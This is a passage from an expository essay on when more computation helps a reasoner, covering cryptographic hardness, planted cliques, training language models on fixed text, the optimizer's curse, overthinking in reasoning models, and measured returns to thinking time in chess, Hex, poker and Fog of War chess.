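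Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can factor these on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. The public key and the intercepted text still determine the message, so an ideal reasoner could read it immediately. The eavesdropper lacks only the computation. If the sender instead scrambles the message with a secret random key of the same length and never reuses the key, the eavesdropper lacks information. Any message of that length could have produced the intercepted text, so even an ideal reasoner could not tell which one did.

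As with perfect chess, even a millionfold speed-up may not be enough. Many ciphers use a secret key of 128 binary digits. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all, so only a better method than trying keys would help.

### What a limited observer can use

Standard information theory treats the encrypted text as just as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what the observer can compute. It starts from the set of prediction rules available to the observer, V, and compares the best prediction with and without the evidence:

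> usable information = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

Y is the unknown fact and X is the evidence. A rule assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and its penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it assigned to the true value. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average penalty any rule in V can achieve without the evidence, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

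Suppose an intercepted message orders either an attack or a retreat, with equal probability. Without the message, the best rule gives each a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the observer's rules can only recognise words, the encrypted text does not reduce the penalty, so its usable information is 0. Once someone has decrypted the text, the same rules identify the order with certainty, and the usable information is 1 bit. (In the toy version of RSA, an eavesdropper could encrypt both orders and see which one matched. Real systems add random digits to prevent this.)

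Xu and colleagues describe this increase as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that the inequality is not violated, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. That seems the better description, since decryption does not raise mutual information.

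The measure is less suitable for a mind that is still looking for a method because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the limit on V covers the time needed to use a rule but not the time needed to find it. For any public key, for example, there is a fast program that decrypts every message encrypted with that key, because the private key is written into the program. If V contains all fast programs, it contains this one, so an encrypted message counts as usable even though nobody can find the program.

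### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues instead ask for the shortest way to describe the data using a program that finishes within a fixed number of steps:

> description length = length of the program + average penalty on the data

The best program is the one that minimizes this total. Its length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing power can find. The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities for real data using a single computing budget for both training a model and using it.

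A long run of alternating zeros and ones has little structure and little randomness. A run of coin tosses has almost no structure and one bit of randomness per toss. A pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret seed of 256 binary digits into a million digits. For an ideal reasoner, those digits contain only the 256 bits of uncertainty about the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem), the digits contain almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. The proof assumes a secure generator, and nobody has proved that secure generators exist.

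Computation can also produce structure. A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a starting row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps, under three different rules.

| Rule | Behaviour of the cells | Progress of the models | Structure found | Apparent randomness |
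|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Fast, then complete | Little | Little |
| 30 | No visible pattern | None | Almost none | The maximum |
| 54 | Shapes that move and collide | Slow and continuing | Much | Some |

Under every rule, the starting row determines the last row, which a program could calculate with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. But the models had to predict the last row without writing out the rows in between.

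In a further experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, they did worse than models that went straight to the answer, which gradually learned how the moving shapes behave. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. They had probably learned just to apply the rule. A reasoner can therefore spend a long time refining shortcuts when somewhat more computation would make an exact method feasible.

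Working backwards can take far more computation. Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of a 32-cell starting row and trained a model to predict, cell by cell, the row that rule 30 produced four steps later. The cells in the later row contain clues to the hidden ones, but the computation needed to use those clues fully grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. If the computation doubles with each hidden cell, as it would for a model that tries every possibility, a thousandfold speed-up allows for only ten more hidden cells and a millionfold speed-up for twenty.

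The order of evidence can affect how much a limited learner gets from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but with enough computation the models found more structure in them. After further training, these models were better than the others at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

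### A hidden group of acquaintances

In these examples an ideal reasoner could work out all or nearly all of the answer. Most real evidence is also incomplete or noisy. The planted clique problem shows how the amount of thought a reasoner needs depends on how much data it has.

In the planted clique problem, a fair coin decides whether each pair of people at a gathering of, say, a million know each other. A host then picks some people at random and introduces them all to one another. The task is to identify this group, the planted clique, from a complete list of who knows whom. The group's size corresponds to the amount of data, since a larger group leaves more evidence in the list.

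If the host picked 10,000 people, counting each guest's acquaintances is enough to find them, because they are the guests who know the most people. Each member knows about 5,000 more people than chance would predict, while an ordinary guest's count typically varies by only about 500.

If the host picked 30 people, no amount of thought can identify them. By chance, the gathering contains about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> other groups of 30 who all know one another, and nothing in the list distinguishes the planted one. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, puts the size above which a planted group can be identified at about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n for a gathering of n people, which is 40 here.

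With a clique of 60 people, the list almost certainly contains enough information. A group of 40 mutual acquaintances would hardly ever form by chance, so a reasoner that examined every group of 40 would find the clique. But there are about 10<sup>192</sup> such groups. Better searches can skip most of them, but no known method runs in polynomial time until the clique is roughly as large as the square root of n, or 1,000 people. Researchers call the range in between a statistical-computational gap. In this range, the evidence is sufficient, but more thinking helps only in enormous quantities.

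The easy end of the range has no sharp edge, because more computation can find somewhat smaller cliques. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, calculated how this trade improves with new methods that count small patterns of connections. For a gathering of a million, their growth rates give these rough numbers of steps, ignoring constant factors that could be large:

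| Clique size | Steps, earlier methods | Steps, new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 303 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 215 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 107 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

If a mind that could only just solve the case in the first row became a million times faster, it could find cliques as small as 303 with the earlier methods and 215 with the new ones. For a clique of 303, switching to the new methods helps as much as running about 6,000 times faster.

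In other problems, more computation can reduce the number of samples needed. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet about detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured quantities. If a standard hardness assumption holds, any polynomial-time method needs more samples than a slower method that a reasoner with unlimited computation could use.

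### When hard problems turn out to be easier

Nobody has proved that the gap for planted cliques is real. Wein explains that researchers can prove that particular families of methods fail, such as those that count triangles and other small patterns, but not that every fast method does. The conjecture that they all fail rests on these partial proofs and on decades of failed attempts to find a better method. Wein warns against overconfidence in such conjectures.

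In October 2026, AI-assisted work refuted two hardness assumptions that had rested on similar support. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The second concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, where the textbook exponent is 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

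The saving is tiny in practice. For a million numbers, n<sup>1.9992</sup> is only about 1% less than n<sup>2</sup>. The refutation matters more as a test of the evidence for hardness. Here too, researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could do no better, but the new algorithm is not one of those kinds.

The discovery also required no new observations, and the faster algorithms could have been derived from published work years earlier. The main ingredient is a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and earlier work had already shown how to convert 3SUM and the route problem into the problem that the new algorithm solves. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other formulas for multiplying matrices, without success.

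The same month, Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The paper gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

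*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft he wrote two years earlier explaining why he believed the three hardness assumptions in the title. His first reason was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. Gasarch now suggests weaker assumptions, such as that no method for 3SUM can get the running-time exponent below 1.5. He also notes that another hardness assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so belief in hardness is sometimes right.

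None of this refutes the planted clique conjecture. But any estimate of how much computation a problem needs depends partly on how good today's methods are, and a mind with years to think could use some of that time to look for better methods.

### Training on a fixed text

Language models allow a more direct experiment, because researchers can fix the text and increase the computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 200 million tokens of web text to find out how good the models could become with unlimited computing power. They measured loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token of text that the models had not trained on. A loss of 3.75 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 to guessing among 24.

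The standard way to use more computation on the same text is to go through it more often and use a larger model. Both helped at first but then made the loss worse, because the models overfitted, learning accidental details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then strengthened the regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They used weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models now did better every time, and the loss closely followed a simple curve:

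> loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N<sup>1.02</sup>

N is the number of parameters in billions. According to the curve, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the best achievable loss, and one ten times larger would be within 0.004. Nearly all computation beyond that point would be wasted.

Kim and colleagues got more out of the same text by training several models of 300 million parameters separately, each from a different random start, and combining their predictions. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, which is the limit for a single model of any size if the curve is right. One explanation is that each model learns different useful features of the text.

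| Method | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | Best measured |
| Stronger regularisation | 3.43 | Limit as the model grows |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | Limit as the number of models grows |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | 3.17 | Limit as both grow |

The standard recipe would need about 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. Each curve flattens, so more computation with the same method soon adds little, but a better method's curve flattens at a lower level. A researcher who had seen only the second row might have concluded that nothing more could be learned from the text.

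The lower three figures are extrapolations, and no one has trained an infinite ensemble. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data. They chose their settings by checking the loss on separate text, so the whole procedure used slightly more evidence than the 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on that text together with the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even text generated by a single model could be used to train a new model of the same size that outperformed it. The generated text contained no facts about the world beyond those in the original, so the improvement must have come from better use of old evidence.

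The approach also worked for mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, each given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Part of that difference came from better training settings, which alone raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8% on the 4 billion tokens.

We don't know how much more an ideal reasoner could learn from the 200 million tokens. When Kim and colleagues extended their curves to an unlimited supply of text, the loss levelled off between 1.89 and 1.96. Some of the difference between those figures and 3.17 must be an information gap, because 200 million tokens leave out a great deal about language and the world. The rest is a computation gap that better methods could still reduce, but we can't tell from the experiment how large each gap is.

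Finzi and colleagues derived a related limit from the known performance curves of neural networks. For a fixed dataset, the structure a model can extract approaches this limit as computing power grows, and only more data raises it. Because the derivation assumes those curves, the limit may reflect the networks as much as the data. They suggest that, with vastly more computation, much simpler programs might account for the same data by simulating the laws of physics that produced it. However, they doubt that any physically possible observer could run such programs.

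## When further thinking makes a decision worse

Some of Kim and colleagues' language models got worse when they were trained on the same text too many times, because they overfitted. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly, so an ideal reasoner would never have this problem. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

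Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof and its assumptions. An agent that chooses now must settle on one action, whatever an observation would have shown. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each possible result, e<sub>k</sub>:

> choosing now = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> P(e<sub>k</sub>) × EU(a | e<sub>k</sub>)
>
> looking first = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(e<sub>k</sub>) × max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | e<sub>k</sub>)

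P(e<sub>k</sub>) is the probability of a result, and EU(a | e<sub>k</sub>) is the expected utility of action a given that result. Looking before acting cannot lower the agent's expected utility, because it could still take the same action whatever the result.

The arithmetic is the same whether a result comes from an observation or a computation, which is why Tuisov could prove that a computation's value, before subtracting the time and effort it takes, is never negative. The proof applies to a physician's calculation only if she gives each result the weight it deserves, the patient's condition and the available treatments don't change while she calculates, and nobody acts differently because she is calculating or because they expect her to.

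Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* shows that the theorem still holds when the evidence is itself uncertain. However, Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) shows that it can fail for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "between 20% and 60%". These arguably include programs like Protos, which has only upper and lower bounds on a probability.

### Choosing the highest estimate

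Suppose a mind estimates the value of several plans and adopts the one with the highest estimate. Every plan is worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. If the mind examines one plan, its estimate is right on average. If it examines two, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 11, so the highest estimate averages 10.5. With ten plans, the highest estimate is almost always 11, but the chosen plan is still worth 10.

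Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours estimates that are too high. If three options have equal value and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the shortfall is 2.0, and with a million it is 4.9.

The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ, because the winner is then more likely to deserve its place. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to an error in their simulation.)

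Disappointment does not always mean a worse choice. In the first example, any plan would have delivered 10. If the plans' true values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, considering 30 plans instead of 3 raises the chosen plan's average true value from 0.60 to 1.44, while its average estimate rises from 1.20 to 2.89.

The choice can get worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the mind in the first example also has a safe plan that it knows is worth 10.5. If it takes its estimates at face value, it will choose the safe plan only when it estimates every other plan at 9.

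| Other plans examined | Value the mind expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| 1 | 10.75 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 10.94 | 10.06 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

Each extra plan it considers makes the mind more optimistic and leaves it worse off. A mind with years to think could examine millions of plans, and the ones it is worst at judging would tend to rank highest.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, "disciplined skepticism", combines each estimate with what the reasoner already believes about options of that kind. In the bell-curve example, this halves every estimate, which removes the disappointment without changing which plan is chosen. In the example with the safe plan, a reasoner who knew the other plans were worth about 10 would disregard their estimates and keep the safe one.

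To make these corrections, the mind needs to know how large its errors usually are. It could detect random errors by repeating its simulations, but this would not reveal a mistake in the model they all use. Comparing past predictions with outcomes might reveal one, but the mind gets no new outcomes while its information is fixed.

### Reasoning past the right answer

Language models can also do worse when they reason for longer about a single question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to produce this effect. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability and a question about how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning.

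In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. On the fruit task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm than the Opus results, where the experimenters set the reasoning budget. When a model sets its own length, it may write more because it is already struggling. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

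A simple calculation shows how checking an answer could make it worse. Suppose each round of checking has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 5% chance of spoiling a right one. Over repeated rounds, accuracy moves towards 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, wherever it starts. One round would raise accuracy from 40% to 50% on a hard question, but lower it from 98% to 93.5% on an easy one. A sound reasoner would avoid this loss by considering how reliable its first answer was and not abandoning it because of a less reliable check.

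In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of a model's reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to finish. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens of reasoning for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

Their evidence of harm on competition problems is less convincing. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and 54.9% with 16,000, a difference of about half a problem in a set of 60. Over that range, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, which would mean 55 fewer correct answers and is inconsistent with the small drop in score.

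In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step of reasoning and made them answer. On a mathematics competition, the model Qwen3 scored 58.3% at the end of its reasoning, but would have scored 91.7% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. No real stopping rule could achieve this, because it would have to know the correct answer. Luck can also inflate the higher score, since a model that tries several answers will sometimes hit the right one by chance. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues tried a practical rule of stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

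*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures the loss differently, by comparing models' final accuracy with the highest accuracy measured during their reasoning. Six open-weight models finished 5.6 to 13.4 points below that peak. But the highest point on a noisy curve tends to overstate the true accuracy there (the optimizer's curse), so the true loss is probably smaller.

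Longer reasoning often does little to improve answers to factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more as it reasoned longer. A model that never learned a fact usually can't deduce it, so the problem seems to be missing information more than too little computation.

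Several newer models benefit greatly from more reasoning. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on large data-analysis tasks for businesses. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use images from inside a piece of apparatus to work out which six operations someone applied from outside. The table compares the lowest and highest reasoning settings in each test.

| Test | Model | Score at lowest setting | Score at highest setting |
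|---|---|---|---|
| Argo-Bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 59.5 |
| Argo-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| Argo-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| CaveBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| CaveBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 8.0 |

The problem persists in the last row, where the same model gained from reasoning on one test and lost on the other. The harm therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may make a model attend to more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. On *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

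Small declines may be due to chance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. However, it attempted each task only once per setting. When they ran another set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

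### Conclusions that go out of date

An agent can reason perfectly and still end up worse off for thinking if its situation changes in the meantime, and the thinking itself may cause the change. Pruss (2026) gives the example of starting a car as an experiment before choosing a bet. This uses petrol, which may be worth more than what the agent learns. A robot that drains its battery while planning a route has the same problem.

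More often, the world changes by itself. Suppose a scout sees the defender's reserve on the northern route, and the reserve has a 10% chance of switching routes each hour. After t hours, the probability that it is on the northern route is:

> ½ × (1 + 0.8<sup>t</sup>)

The chance that the scout's report is still correct is 90% after one hour, 66% after five and almost exactly 50% after a day. An attacker who spends five hours perfecting a plan for the southern route may have an excellent plan for a situation that no longer exists. A mind a thousand times faster could do the same analysis in 18 seconds, during which the chance that the reserve has moved is only about 0.06%. But this speed helps only if the mind then acts, because after a whole day of thinking, the report will be as out of date for it as for anyone else.

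Reasoning that would otherwise help can also hurt under a deadline. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had 25 minutes to repair neural networks that another agent had sabotaged. Google's Gemini 4 Neon recovered an average of 37% of the lost performance at medium reasoning effort, but only 28% at its highest. On nine of the problems, giving it two hours at the highest effort raised the average from 25% to 83%. The longer runs also allowed more tests of the network, but the highest effort seems to have done worse mainly because the model had too little time. A faster machine would ease that problem without changing how the model reasons.

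Even when a mind finishes thinking in time, a new observation may overturn one of its assumptions. Zhang points out that deleting the false assumption may not be enough, because an earlier summary may have incorporated it without recording its source. The mind may then have to rebuild its conclusions from evidence it still trusts. If it had spent years of subjective time on those conclusions, it would have much more to rebuild, though it could also rebuild them quickly.

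### When others expect an agent to think

Thinking can also do harm because of how other people respond to it. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The agent initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

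If the agent doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box. Before looking, it values that choice at only 50 cents, because looking cannot change what is already in the boxes. This assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice would cause. The rain is irrelevant, and the example would work equally well if the predictor had guessed whether the agent would do a calculation.

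The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which each player chooses a program and pays for the computation it uses. One of their examples is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players play 100 rounds, with these invented scores for each round:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A simple program called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two players using it get 300 points each. Either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, but would have to count the rounds to do so. If counting lowers that player's score by 3 points, it isn't worth doing.

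Now suppose the penalty for computation falls to a thousandth of what it was, and both players know it. Counting is now worthwhile, so each expects the other to defect in the last round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Both defect throughout and get about 100 points each. A player who could secretly count at the lower penalty would have gained, so the harm comes from each player knowing that the other can do it too.

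In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a related problem he called commitment races. Suppose two agents each demand a share of £10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than that. If one agent has a reputation for working out what its rival will demand and then accepting the rest, the rival can demand £9. If the first agent were sure to demand £5 whatever its rival did, the rival would do best to demand £5 too.

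Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking too carefully about the other. An agent that thinks first may work out that its rival has already committed and that giving in is its best option. Kokotajlo worries that agents will rush to commit before they understand the consequences. If both commit to demanding £9, both get nothing.

An agent that always takes the best action available can't avoid this by ignoring what it has worked out. Once it has concluded that its rival will demand £9, demanding £5 would bring it nothing and accepting £1 would bring it £1, so it will give in. To hold firm, it has to choose a policy in advance and follow it even when another action looks better. Its rival must also be able to tell that it will follow the policy. Otherwise the rival may still demand £9, and the agent's firmness will cost it the remaining £1.

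In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain if neither used the count of rounds, but each would be tempted to use it in the last round. A promise to ignore the count would work only if something enforced the promise, or if each player could inspect the other's program and see that it did not count rounds.

When no other agent is involved, ignoring a result is easier, provided the reasoner knows which results to distrust and its earlier choice is still available. Even then, ignoring the result may not undo the harm. Schwarz describes a person who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense but could first find out who the villain is. Working out the answer halfway through the book would also spoil the suspense, and deciding to ignore the answer would not bring it back.

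## Measured returns to thinking time in games, mathematics and forecasting

When to stop thinking about a problem depends on which of the four shapes its performance profile follows, and only measurement can determine the shape. Researchers have measured these profiles in several fields, which differ in how much of the information needed to find the answer is available to the thinker. A chess player or mathematician has all of it and still has to work out the answer, while an election forecaster lacks facts that thinking can't supply.

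### Doubling the time in chess

The effect of thinking time is easy to measure in chess programs, or engines, because they can play thousands of games against copies of themselves that have more time. Testers report the results in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the higher-rated player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win. A 100-point lead predicts a score of 64%, and a 200-point lead 76%.

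The table shows how many points each engine gained when it had twice as long per move as an identical copy of itself. The results come from rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, a set of experiments from October 2021.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws, first and last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 84%, 89% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65%, 76% |
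| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 58%, 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 39%, 44% |

Fruit, the weakest of the four, gained about as much from the last doubling as from the first. Stockfish 14 gained much less from each doubling, and its gain fell by more than a third from the first to the last.

Draws explain much of the difference in rating gains. In the first match, Stockfish 14 with two seconds won about five games for every loss to the copy with one second. Fruit won fewer than four for every loss, yet it gained three times as many rating points because far fewer of its games were drawn. In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair found that the gain per doubling falls much less if the calculation leaves out draws.

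Extra time therefore still helps a strong engine find better moves, but most of those moves no longer change the result. If only the result matters, they are worth nothing, like a calculation that cannot change the physician's choice. Better moves change the result more often when games are harder to draw. *Useful data*, a collection of tests from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in one-minute games. The newer version led by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 points from openings that favour one side.

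The same tests show how much thinking time a better method can save. In one-minute games, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, while in ten-second games, six times as long was enough.

Returns look steadier over the longer history of computer chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go the figure was 246 points. Software improved over the same decades, so some of this gain may be due to better methods. But in an older test that changed only the thinking time, Stockfish gained 218 points when given eight times as long, again about 73 per doubling, and lost only five games in 1,000. With eight processors and no extra time it gained 179, so parallel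 work was somewhat less useful than the same amount done in sequence.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured one program over a much wider range. Its neural network learned chess in two and a half days by playing against itself. The program can choose a move from the network's initial evaluation alone, or it can run searches, each of which explores one line of play a little further.

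| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches added 798 points, and the next 99,900 added 795. Each tenfold increase added fewer points than the one before, but even the last added a substantial number. The decline may look slightly steeper than it is, because the program ran several searches at once in the last two rows, which can make each search less useful.

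### Training in place of search

A designer can also spend computation before play, on training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of the trade-off between training and search, using about 200 networks trained to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

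Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, since a search deals with only one position while training has to prepare for all of them. The trade-off favours training when a program will play many games, because training is done once and search is repeated at every move. For a single unusual decision, search may be the better use of computation.

A Hex program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that if one player draws 100 random numbers and the other draws 200, the second player also has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest number. Perhaps more computation similarly gives a program more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago.

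In Hex, more search stops helping once a program plays perfectly. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones's best networks matched it. As a network searched more, its rating rose along an S-shaped curve.

### Games with nothing left to work out

Othello, the game that Russell's program played, has also been solved on its full-sized board. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions, but a program that uses the solution can always secure at least a draw. More thinking could not improve its result against a perfect opponent, though it could help the program choose, among moves that preserve the draw, the one most likely to provoke a mistake from a fallible opponent.

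A poker player with nothing left to work out still can't know how a hand will turn out. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. The computation took 200 computers 68.5 days, or 900 years of work by a single processor core. Even an opponent who knew the strategy and countered it perfectly would win only about 0.001 big blinds per game on average (a big blind is the game's basic bet).

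Luck moves the result of a typical game by about five big blinds, some 5,000 times the perfect opponent's average gain. Bowling and colleagues calculate that a perfect opponent who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. Computation has almost closed the gap to perfect play, but the other player's cards and the cards still to come remain unknown. More thinking could still help against a weak player, because the strategy is designed to be safe against every opponent, not to exploit anyone's habits. Exploiting those habits would require a record of the opponent's games, like the past choices of the defender that the attacker studied.

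Fog of War chess combines the two kinds of difficulty. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but each player sees only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Zhang and Sandholm also matched Obscuro against copies of itself with half the thinking time, playing 10,000 games at each time setting.

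| Time per move | Score against a copy with half the time | Equivalent Elo gain | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 | 9% |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 | 15% |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 | 16% |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 | 16% |

Draws can't explain the decline here, because they stayed rare. One possible reason is that hidden pieces decide more of the games once both sides calculate well. Another is that Obscuro analyses a random sample of at most a few hundred board arrangements at each move, when a million may be possible. Extra time deepens the analysis of that sample but doesn't make it more representative. The matches alone don't establish whether the decline comes from the hidden information or from a weakness in the program.

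### The price of a straight line

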